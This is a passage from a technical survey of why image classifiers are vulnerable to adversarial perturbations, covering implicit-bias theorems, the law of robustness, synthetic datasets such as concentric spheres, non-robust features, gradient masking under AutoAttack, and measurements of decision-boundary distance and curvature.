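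But the constants in this second theorem are poor. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for images of CIFAR-10 size. If a quarter of the neurons are active and oppose the label, the bound on the perturbation for a score of 3 is about 141, more than twice the length of the image. Melamed and colleagues call the limit on the number of neurons a technical limitation of their proof. For networks of realistic size, the evidence is the gradient theorem and their experiments.

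### Why smaller initial weights give partial robustness

The off-manifold slope is proportional to the initial scale of the weights, so starting with weights a tenth as large makes it ten times smaller. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also shrinks the slope, but more slowly. Each training step multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, and the gradient from the data does not reverse this shrinkage. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking ŵᵢ tenfold takes about 46,000 steps, or 118 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set in batches of 128 images.

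Neither remedy can make the margin arbitrarily large. If the score has slope g₁ within the subspace and g₂ orthogonal to it, the distance to a flat boundary is

|N(x)| / √(g₁² + g₂²)

Reducing g₂ to zero raises this distance only to |N(x)|/g₁. Clean training with small initial weights or weight decay should therefore give partial robustness, because it can remove the weakness in off-manifold directions but the attacker can still move within the subspace.

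Melamed and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network, dividing the initial weights of the first layer by various factors. One dataset consisted of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, the other of MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They attacked 200 points with PGD. With smaller initial weights, attacks orthogonal to the subspace and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations. Attacks within the subspace needed almost the same perturbation as before.

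In both datasets, the researchers had forced the data into a subspace. In the original CIFAR-10, the other 2,856 directions contain 5% of the variance, so gradients there are small but not zero. Each of these directions has on average about 1/250 of the variance of one of the main 216, which suggests that training corrects the random weights there, but slowly. Real images may also lie on a curved manifold, where a gradient that is orthogonal to the manifold at one image need not be orthogonal at another. Melamed and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

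### A large margin in weight space

Leftover random weights are not the only cause. Training can also move the weights towards a non-robust solution. When many settings of the weights fit the data, gradient descent favours some of them, and this preference is its implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, determined the bias for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks, trained with the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). Once the network labels every training example correctly, the loss can still fall, so the weights θ keep growing. Their direction converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution of this problem:

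minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example, with labels yᵢ = ±1

For a linear classifier without a constant term, this maximizes the distance from the closest training example to the decision boundary, because that distance is 1/‖w‖₂. For a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small does not necessarily maximize this distance. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the two goals conflict.

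Take d training examples, one on each coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin, half with label 1 and half with label −1. Both of the following networks have one neuron per example xⱼ, whose output they multiply by that example's label:

- In network A, neuron j computes max(2xⱼ·x/d − 1, 0).
- In network B, neuron j computes max(xⱼ·x/d, 0).

Both networks give every example a score of exactly 1 or −1, with the right sign. In network A, each example activates its own neuron, while the input of every other neuron is −1, well below the threshold. For d = 3,072, no perturbation shorter than 27.7 can flip a label in network A. In network B, the inputs of the other neurons are exactly at the threshold, so any small increase activates them. A perturbation of length 2.8 towards all 1,536 examples of the other class changes an example's score from 1 to −1. Yet B is the better solution to the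 optimization problem above, because its sum of squared weights is 3,073, compared with 6,148 for A.

Vardi and his co-authors prove a general version for m nearly orthogonal training examples of length √d. Some network withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d, but every network that satisfies the first-order conditions changes its label on every training example under a perturbation of length at most √(d/m) times a constant that depends on the balance of the classes. The same direction, the sum of all examples weighted by their labels, can be used to change the label of every example, regardless of the network's width or starting point.

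With 3,072 dimensions, the theorem covers at most 1,024 exactly orthogonal examples, and far fewer random ones. Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness beyond this limit in experiments with up to d^1.5 random examples. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest one, and a perturbation much shorter than √d along a single direction flipped all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice. The theorem describes only the limit of training, not how the decision regions move during training.

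### Clustered data, and a different activation function

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result above from training examples to new ones. Their data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, with normal noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 around each centre. Every cluster has one label. With at least k(ln d)² training examples, the trained network labels nearly all new examples correctly, however many neurons it has. Some network withstands perturbations of length √d/8, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k), along the same direction for all examples, flips nearly every label the trained network assigns.

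The two networks differ in how many clusters affect the score near a given image. In the robust network, only one neuron is active there, so the attacker has to work against a single cluster. The trained network, like a linear classifier, is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once, so small movements along each of them add up. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same data does not have this weakness. If the clusters are tight, an attacker needs a perturbation proportional to √d to fool it. The clean examples therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier, and the vulnerability on this data comes from the network and its training.

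The theorem describes how distances grow with d, and it is uninformative for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. For d = 3,072, orthogonal centres and very tight clusters (σ = 1/√d), its conditions allow at most nine clusters. With nine clusters, √(d/k) is 18 even without the unspecified constant, while the guarantee for the robust network is only 6.9. For σ = 1, the conditions don't allow even one cluster.

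Min and Vidal (2024) reply in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that the outcome also depends on the activation function. They study the same kind of clustered data but replace ReLU with a polynomial version of ReLU. Under gradient flow, each neuron then tends to align with the centre of a single cluster. The resulting classifier withstands attacks of a constant radius, while the ReLU network fails under attacks of small radius.

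A polynomial such as a cube can help because it suppresses many small contributions and keeps one large one. Cubing each neuron's output in Network B leaves the scores on the training examples at 1 and −1. But the perturbation of length 2.8 now raises the output of each opposing neuron by (4/d)³ instead of 4/d, and all 1,536 together change the score by about 0.000003. The shortest perturbation that flips a label now has length about 39, half the distance between two examples, which is as robust as any classifier can be on this data. This robustness depends on the clusters being nearly orthogonal, and it's unclear whether photographs of cats and trucks have any comparable structure.

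### Networks that stay close to their initial weights

A very wide network can fit its training data while moving each weight only a little. Researchers call this lazy training. The network's output is then nearly linear in its weights, which makes it easier to analyze. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons, where each neuron's weight vector ends within C/√m of its initial value for some constant C. The images have length 1 but can otherwise follow any distribution.

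Such a network's score is of order 1, but its slope with respect to the image is at least √d/4, because the initial random weights still dominate the slope. A single step of length about 1/√d along the gradient is enough to flip the label. The result holds for all networks in this range at once, regardless of training method, so even adversarial training fails if the weights must stay in this range. At least 90% of images have a misclassified input within a distance of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

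The proof requires a width m between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If the constants are 1, no width satisfies both conditions until the input dimension d reaches about 3 million, so the experiments are more informative for images of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1 at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels. All networks had a test error below 1%. The perturbation needed to flip a label shrank roughly as 1/√d, and it grew when the weights could move further during training. They also tested adversarial training on 784-pixel images with perturbations of length 0.2. Robust accuracy was zero when the weights had to stay well within 25/√m of their initial values, but when the weights could move slightly further, PGD could not fool the networks at all.

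An analysis from April 2026 reaches a more favourable conclusion for clean training. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study the limit of infinite width, in which a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines how the network learns. The task is regression: the network estimates a smooth function f* from n noisy measurements. Its adversarial risk is the expected squared difference between f*(x) and the network's worst output within distance r of x. For functions of smoothness s in a fixed number of dimensions d, no method can achieve a better rate than

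r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The first term is unavoidable because f* changes within the radius r, and the second is the usual error from learning from noisy data. Hou and his co-authors prove that ordinary training, without adversarial examples, attains this rate up to a constant factor if s > d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

If training continues until the network fits the noise, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nrᵈ). About nrᵈ training points lie within the attacker's reach, up to a constant. The network reproduces the noise at each of them, and the attacker picks the point with the largest error. The largest of N normal errors grows like √(2 ln N), so its square grows like log N. Hou and his co-authors show that the same happens with a modified kernel for which fitting the noise doesn't harm ordinary accuracy. With that kernel, the network has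 narrow spikes at the training points, which random test points rarely hit but an attacker can find. In their experiments on two synthetic datasets and a medical one, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued.

The two analyses are compatible because they make different assumptions. Wang and colleagues let the dimension grow, while Hou and colleagues keep it fixed and allow constants that depend on it. Hou and colleagues also start with a network made of two identical halves whose outputs cancel, so the initial score is zero everywhere. This removes the random initial slope that the attack in Wang and colleagues' theorem relies on. Neither analysis transfers directly to CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions and r = 0.5, nrᵈ is practically zero, so the overfitting theorem is vacuous there. The theorem also requires noisy labels, and most CIFAR-10 labels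 are correct.

### The law of robustness

The number of weights matters in a different way: too small a network may be unable to fit the data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant L of a classifier is the largest change in its score per unit of perturbation length, so an image with a score of 1 has a margin of at least 1/L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on L for networks that fit noisy labels. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes it with its constants:

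L ≥ (ε / (2⁹√c)) · √( nd / (p log(60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) )

Here n is the number of training examples, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1, and the network's mean squared training error is at least ε below the variance of the label noise. W limits the range of the parameters, J limits how fast the output changes with them, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant c comes from an assumption about the images, isoperimetry: for any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a value more than t from the mean is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). Without constants and logarithms, the law is

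L ≳ ε√(nd/p)

The proof is a counting argument. Isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant on most inputs, so the probability that one fixed function matches the noise in n labels is at most about exp(−ε²nd/(cL²)), apart from a constant in the exponent. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about ε²nd/(cL²), and solving for L gives the law.

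For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with 1 million parameters has √(nd/p) = 12.4, and one with 36.5 million, the size of a WideResNet-28-10, has 2.05. The ratio falls to 1 at 154 million parameters. On this reading of the law, common CIFAR-10 networks seem somewhat too small for the smoothest possible fit.

The exact theorem gives a much weaker bound. It requires nε² ≥ 9⁴ log(8/δ), which for 50,000 images and 95% confidence means ε ≥ 0.82. Since ε cannot exceed the noise variance, the labels would have to be almost as random as coin flips. Even then, with c = W = J = 1, the bound for the WideResNet is only L ≥ 0.0016. Images in the theorem have a length of about 1, and any function that equals 1 at one such image and −1 at another already needs L ≥ 1. The bound is therefore of interest here only for how it scales with n, d and p, and the theorem does not establish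 that scaling at this size.

The law also does not describe which of the functions a network can represent will result from training. It gives a necessary number of parameters, but in the setting of Frei and colleagues a network of any width ends up non-robust. L is the score's maximum steepness over the whole input space. A large L therefore does not imply that the score is steep near actual images, so the law sets no upper limit on their margins.

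Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For arbitrary distributions in a bounded region, L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is almost no growth.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization, meaning whether robustness on the training images carries over to new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared loss. If a function has training error R and Lipschitz constant L, an attacker with radius ρ can raise its training error to at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, the error is at least the noise variance σ², with or without an attack. The gap between robust test and training error is therefore at least

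σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

Suppose that σ² = 0.25 and that a network with L = 2 fits its training labels exactly. At ρ = 0.1, its robust training error is at most 0.04, but its robust test error is at least 0.25. A smooth network that fits noise can therefore be robust on the training set and still fail on new images, although in this argument the noise causes the failure, not the attack.

More and his co-authors derive lower bounds on L from this gap. For the whole class of Lipschitz functions, the bound still grows as n^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, it also depends on the attack radius and the size of that loss. This refined bound is positive only if ε exceeds 2Cn^(−1/d) plus further terms, for an unspecified constant C. At CIFAR-10 size, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and ε is below 1, so the bound can be positive only if C is smaller than about one half. More and his co-authors report no experiments,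 and their result does not yet cover cross-entropy, the loss that image classifiers normally use.

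## Experiments on data built to test an explanation

When a network trained on photographs is fragile, either no classifier can be both accurate and robust on those photographs, or training fails to find one that is. Nobody can compute the best possible classifier for real photographs, so several groups have built datasets for which the best classifier is known, or have altered real photographs to remove or add one suspected cause of fragility.

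### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a simple classification problem. Each example is a random point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. A classifier only has to measure the distance from the origin, and training data is unlimited.

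"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, and the network made no errors on 20 million new points. The paper then attacked the network with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step, so the point stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. Two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart.

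A perturbation of 0.18 is more than half the gap between the two spheres. An attacker who may leave the inner sphere needs a perturbation of only 0.15 to reach the boundary midway between them, which has a radius of 1.15. The errors at 0.18 are surprising because they lie on the inner sphere itself, among the kind of points the network saw in training, so off-manifold directions cannot explain them.

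Concentration of measure explains part of the result. For any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n. With n = 500, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.22 for an error rate of 3 in 10 million. The second rate is roughly the highest compatible with 10 million error-free tests on that sphere, so the network was somewhat more fragile than its error rate required. But a far more robust network, with an average distance of 0.36, would need an error rate below about 1 in 10¹⁵. Gilmer and his co-authors also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the bound.

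In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, but in 100 dimensions the average distance settled at about 0.7.

### How wrong coefficients average out

A simpler network makes it possible to see what training got wrong. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates z, the boundary is

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

The network is perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. After training on 1 million points, most of the coefficients were outside it, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points.

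Suppose that half of the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that all of them are wrong. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is close to 0.8, the average coefficient, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and practically never reaches 1. An attacker can shift the point towards the coordinates with coefficient 1.1. Once those coordinates account for more than five sixths of the squared length, the sum exceeds 1 and the predicted label flips. For a typical point, this takes a perturbation of about 0.36.

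Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a perfect solution. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Higher confidence on typical points lowers the cross-entropy loss, and a few bad coefficients barely raise the loss on those points.

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that robust solutions to this problem exist and that a different method can find one from a modest amount of data. They connect any two points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, so nearly all of them connect to one another, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart and stay isolated. A small perturbation of a new point doesn't change which group it joins.

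Unlike the spheres, which vary equally in all directions, real images vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and counted everything past a certain point along it as an error, choosing the point so that 1% of the digits were errors. The average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its average distance was only 1.3. So the test error on MNIST does not force errors to be this close, and something else must make the network fragile.

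### Faces and digits with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built datasets that look like slightly blurred photographs. They fitted a mixture of factor analyzers to the images of each class in MNIST and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". This model combines many Gaussians, each of which varies mainly along ten directions for faces and six for digits, with only a little noise in the others. They then drew new training and test images from the fitted models.

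Because the researchers know the probability density of each class exactly, they can compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the class with the higher density at the given image. No classifier can be more accurate on average. On all 15 datasets (12 of faces and three of digits), its accuracy was close to 100%.

The classifier's robustness depends on the noise in the thin directions. Suppose this noise has the same small standard deviation σ in every cloud, and all the clouds have the same spread along their flat directions. The density then falls off so steeply away from each cloud that the classifier in effect picks the class with the closest flat surface. Let D be the smallest distance between the surfaces of the two classes. A typical image lies practically on its own surface and at least D from any surface of the other class. A perturbation of length r changes each of these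 distances by at most r, so it cannot change the label if r is below D/2. This holds in any number of dimensions.

The best classifier is fragile if one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Suppose the two classes have the same mean in that direction, but class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and class 2 of 0.5, and the other directions favour neither class. An image of class 1 then needs to move only 0.028 from the mean in that direction before class 2 becomes more likely. If the other directions favour class 1 by a factor of 10⁴⁰, the distance is still only 0.14. Changing the label is correct, because images this far from the mean come more often from class 2.

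Richardson and Weiss made both versions of the data. In the symmetric version, σ is 0.01 in every cloud. In the asymmetric version, each class has an additional broad cloud with σ = 0.5. They let the attacker use perturbations of any length and recorded the average ℓ2 length at which the label changed. For the best classifier of male and female faces, this average was 3.3 on the symmetric data and 0.9 on the asymmetric data. On these faces, perturbations shorter than 1.5 are almost invisible, while those of about 3 are noticeable.

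They then trained convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, on the symmetric data, where the best classifier is robust. They also trained two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a large margin to the closest training examples. A linear SVM separates the classes with a plane. An RBF SVM compares the input x with stored training examples xᵢ and takes the sign of a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), plus a constant, so that nearby examples count most. For the "smiling" dataset, the average perturbations were:

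| Classifier | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| RBF SVM | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

The convolutional network was accurate but fragile on all 15 datasets. More filters, more layers and up to a million training images brought no significant improvement.

### What the comparison rules out

The most accurate classifier on the symmetric data is also robust, so neither high dimension nor a conflict between accuracy and robustness can explain the network's fragility. A shortage of training examples cannot explain it either, since the RBF SVM learned a much more robust classifier from the same images. The remaining explanation is the network and its training, which Frei and colleagues also identified as the source of the problem in their theorem on clustered data.

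A preference for large margins does not by itself make a classifier robust. The linear SVM also prefers large margins, but no plane separates these classes well, and it was the most fragile classifier. An RBF SVM loses its advantage if the terms in its sum fall off too slowly with distance, because it then behaves like a linear SVM. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports the same effect on an easy image task, where narrowing the kernel of an RBF SVM raised its robustness score from 0.16 to 0.32.

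Caution about the RBF SVM is warranted because the theorems cover only the best classifier, while attacks give only upper bounds on the distances for trained classifiers. It is also less clear what happens on real photographs. Richardson and Weiss found the same ranking on five CelebA attributes and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but on CIFAR-10 the RBF SVM was on average 7 percentage points less accurate than the network. Nobody knows the best classifier for these photographs, so accuracy and robustness may well conflict there.

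The asymmetric data also weakens the common argument that generative classifiers should be hard to fool because they model the whole image. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the true model of the data, and a perturbation of 0.9 was enough to fool it.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the problem in the data. They call any function f from images to numbers a feature, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. For two classes with labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the threat model:

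useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

For example, let f average 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other. If an attacker can move f by 0.1 on every image, the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move f by 0.5, the correlation falls to −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. There is no reason for ordinary training to favor one kind of feature over the other, since both are equally predictive on clean images.

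To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Take an adversarially trained network, and let g(x) be the activations in its last hidden layer.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another image x₀ at random, regardless of its class.
3. Change x₀ by gradient descent until its activations are close to g(x).
4. Add the resulting image to the new training set with the label y.

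The new image and x share the features that the adversarially trained network uses. The new image's other features come from x₀ and should have no relation to the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a fresh network on the new images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. The network had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy against their attacks.

This second network never trained on adversarial examples, but the network used to filter the images did. The filtered images therefore contain information from adversarial training, and the second network's robustness comes at least partly from that information. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset in the same way with an ordinarily trained network. Ordinary training on that dataset gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

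A separate experiment gives better evidence that non-robust features exist. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class at random for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then relabelled it to match. The images look mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them classified the original test images with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of real photographs.

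This is compatible with the result on synthetic faces. Photographs contain brittle but predictive patterns, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. Networks also become fragile on data whose best classifier is robust, so removing these patterns may not be enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes and mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features.

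### The filtered images under AutoAttack

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) trained four kinds of network on the filtered dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published and tested them with stronger attacks. The table gives accuracies in percent, for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 except in the last column.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, length 0.25 |
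|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 65.25 | 63.73 | 0.47 | 10.42 |
| AlexNet | 57.07 | 26.58 | 0.62 | 8.11 |
| VGG11 | 68.41 | 47.49 | 6.94 | 26.33 |
| ResNet20 | 72.36 | 35.71 | 0.19 | 7.21 |

Most of the robustness measured with PGD came from gradient masking, as the individual attacks in AutoAttack show. In the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255, the simple network had an accuracy of 60.02% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but zero under APGD with the logit-ratio loss and 0.07% under Square Attack. Saturated logits would produce this pattern. The networks were extremely confident on nearly all test images, and during training the gradient almost vanished on the images they classified correctly.

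Some accuracy remained at the smaller radius, especially for VGG11. Tsilivis and colleagues give no figures for ordinary CIFAR-10 training at that radius, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from the filter. They also trained new networks instead of testing the original ones, and chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD. This favours networks on which PGD fails for any reason, including masking. The test shows that the filtered images do not reliably produce robust networks, but another training procedure might do better with them.

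Tsilivis and colleagues had meanwhile tried to optimize a training set for robustness directly. Their method, adv-KIP, uses kernel regression, which predicts the label of an image x from training images X and labels Y by a formula:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

K measures the similarity between images, here with the neural tangent kernel. Because the prediction is an explicit function of the training data, one can compute how a small change to each training image would affect it. The method repeatedly draws a batch of other images, attacks them with PGD, and changes the training images to reduce the loss on the attacked batch, so this dataset is also built using adversarial examples.

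On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the optimized images raised one kernel classifier's accuracy under PGD from 0.07% to 42.94% and lowered its clean accuracy by less than one point. A simple convolutional network trained normally on the optimized CIFAR-10 images looked even more robust under PGD at 8/255, but its accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack. It reached 72.10% clean accuracy and 67.03% under PGD, compared with 58.07% and 31.49% for the same network with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 26.18% accuracy under AutoAttack.

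The timing also suggests masking. The simple network's accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had already reached zero. From then on, the network could reduce its loss only by becoming more confident.

### Adding constant pixels to photographs

Melamed and colleagues proved that training leaves random weights in directions in which the data does not vary. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such directions by spreading out the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image and filling the gaps with a constant value. In the main experiment, each image grows from 32 × 32 to 160 × 160 pixels, and 24 of every 25 pixels are constant.

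Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the expanded images without adversarial examples, and clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. They attribute the gain to broken symmetries among the weights, which make training easier. Another possible explanation is that the network's first layer moves its filters in steps of two pixels, which loses less detail in an expanded image than in a small one.

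Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 fell from 0.01% to 0.00% under AutoAttack and from 0.07% to 0.00% under PGD. The ordinary network already had practically no robustness at this radius, though Bai and colleagues describe the drop as a trade-off for higher accuracy. Comparing the two networks' margins would require tests at much smaller radii.

Resetting all inserted pixels to the constant after an attack on the expanded image raised accuracy to 88.11% for PGD and 86.25% for AutoAttack. The perturbations thus depended heavily on the inserted pixels, and the network's output was very sensitive to these off-manifold directions.

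These percentages do not measure robustness to changes in the original pixels, because the attacker did not know about the reset. In the ℓ∞ norm each pixel has its own allowance, so the attack also changed the original pixels, but it optimised those changes to work together with changes to the inserted pixels. An adaptive attacker would leave the inserted pixels alone and search only among the 3,072 original values. Bai and colleagues did not run that attack and do not claim to offer a defence. Accuracy after the reset was also far lower under a basic ten-step attack (60.02%) than under the much stronger AutoAttack, which is another warning sign.

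They repeated the experiment with different expansion factors F (F = 5 in the main experiment) and different strides. The stride is the step by which the first layer moves its filters. In 20 of 24 combinations, accuracy under AutoAttack after the reset was between about 22% and 91%. In the other four (F = 2 with stride 2, F = 3 with stride 3, and F = 2 and F = 4 with stride 4), the reset did not help, and accuracy was at most 0.01%.

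Bai and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the network learning less sharply that the inserted pixels are constant when F is a multiple of the stride. The weights suggest another explanation, which also covers F = 2 with stride 4. In all four failures the stride is a multiple of F, so the filters always line up with the grid in the same way, and each first-layer weight is applied either only to original pixels or only to inserted ones. If the inserted value is zero, the weights applied to inserted pixels receive no gradient from the data, and weight decay shrinks them by a factor of more than 10,000 over the 200 passes of this training run. The inserted pixels then have almost no influence, so the attack has to work through the original pixels, and a reset cannot undo it.

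In the other combinations, at least some weights meet original pixels at one filter position and inserted pixels at another. These weights stay large during training because the network needs them to recognize the picture, and an attacker can exploit them through the inserted pixels. If this explanation is right, off-manifold sensitivity in convolutional networks has two sources, the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues analyzed and the trained weights that the network applies at every position. Weight decay can remove the first but not the second. Measuring the first-layer weights in both kinds of combination would test this explanation directly, but Bai and colleagues do not report those measurements.

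## Measurements of decision regions in trained networks

Even for real photographs, researchers can estimate how far a trained network's decision boundary is from an image, in which directions it comes close, and how sharply it bends.

### The shortest perturbation

PGD looks for a high loss within a fixed radius, which makes it a poor tool for measuring distance. DeepFool, a method by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, looks for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label:

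1. For each wrong class k, compute the lead F_k of the true class's logit over that of class k, and the gradient of F_k with respect to the image.
2. Treat every F_k as linear. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is then F_k/‖∇F_k‖₂, as for a linear classifier.
3. Move the image to the closest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

DeepFool estimates an input's margin, its distance to the nearest decision boundary, by repeatedly making a linear approximation of the classifier and stepping to the approximate boundary. If the predicted class's score leads the closest class's by 3 and the gradient of that lead has length 10, the first step has length 0.3. The length of the final perturbation is an upper bound on the margin, since a shorter perturbation may exist. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network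 boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) uses DeepFool because slower attacks are harder to tune and generally find very similar perturbations. FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, uses the same linear approximation but also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

DeepFool can also measure the margin along a chosen set of directions if the attacker projects each gradient onto those directions before taking a step. Even a flat boundary makes a network fragile along some directions and robust along others. For such a boundary, the margin along the chosen directions is the overall margin divided by s, where s is the share of the length of the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it) that lies within those directions. If the overall margin is 0.3, an attacker needs a perturbation of 0.33 in directions that contain 90% of the normal's length, and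 one of 30 in directions that contain 1%.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, measured how far images moved before ordinary networks changed their labels, using a version of PGD that stops at the first label change. Their figures imply average ℓ2 distances of about 1.0 on MNIST, 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over all pixel values, these perturbations would change each value by about 9, 1.4 and 0.1 steps, respectively, on the 0 to 255 scale. The CIFAR-10 average covers only planes and cars, and the ImageNet average only goldfish and white sharks. Still, 0.30 is well below the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, which fits the near-zero robust accuracy of ordinary networks.

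### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The prediction above assumes a flat boundary. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) measured how flat the boundary is in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the closest point on each network's boundary and computed the curvature there in every direction along the surface. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, but a few were substantial, and the boundary bent one way more often than the other.

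Curvature affects how far an attacker must move sideways to reach the decision boundary. If the boundary bends towards the image with curvature κ, moving sideways by t reduces the remaining distance by about κt²/2. With a margin of 0.3, the attacker reaches the boundary after moving about 0.8 sideways if κ = 1, and about 8 if κ = 0.01.

The boundary curves in largely the same directions near different images. Fawzi and his co-authors collected the directions in which it curves most near 100 training images and extracted the ones that these images share. The boundary near new images was also unusually curved along the shared directions. The first 200 make up 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions, and the table shows how much of the length of various perturbations lies within these 200 directions.

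| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

About 40% of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation lies in these 200 directions, compared with 1% for the difference between two photographs. The network is thus most fragile in directions along which photographs differ very little.

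Noise confined to the 200 directions also changed LeNet's predictions much more often than equally strong noise confined to the other 2,872. Fawzi and colleagues connect this to the boundary's curvature, but a flat boundary would produce a similar effect. Because 64% of the normal's length lies in the 200 directions, noise there moves an image about three times as far towards the boundary as equally strong noise elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the network's sensitivity comes from curvature.

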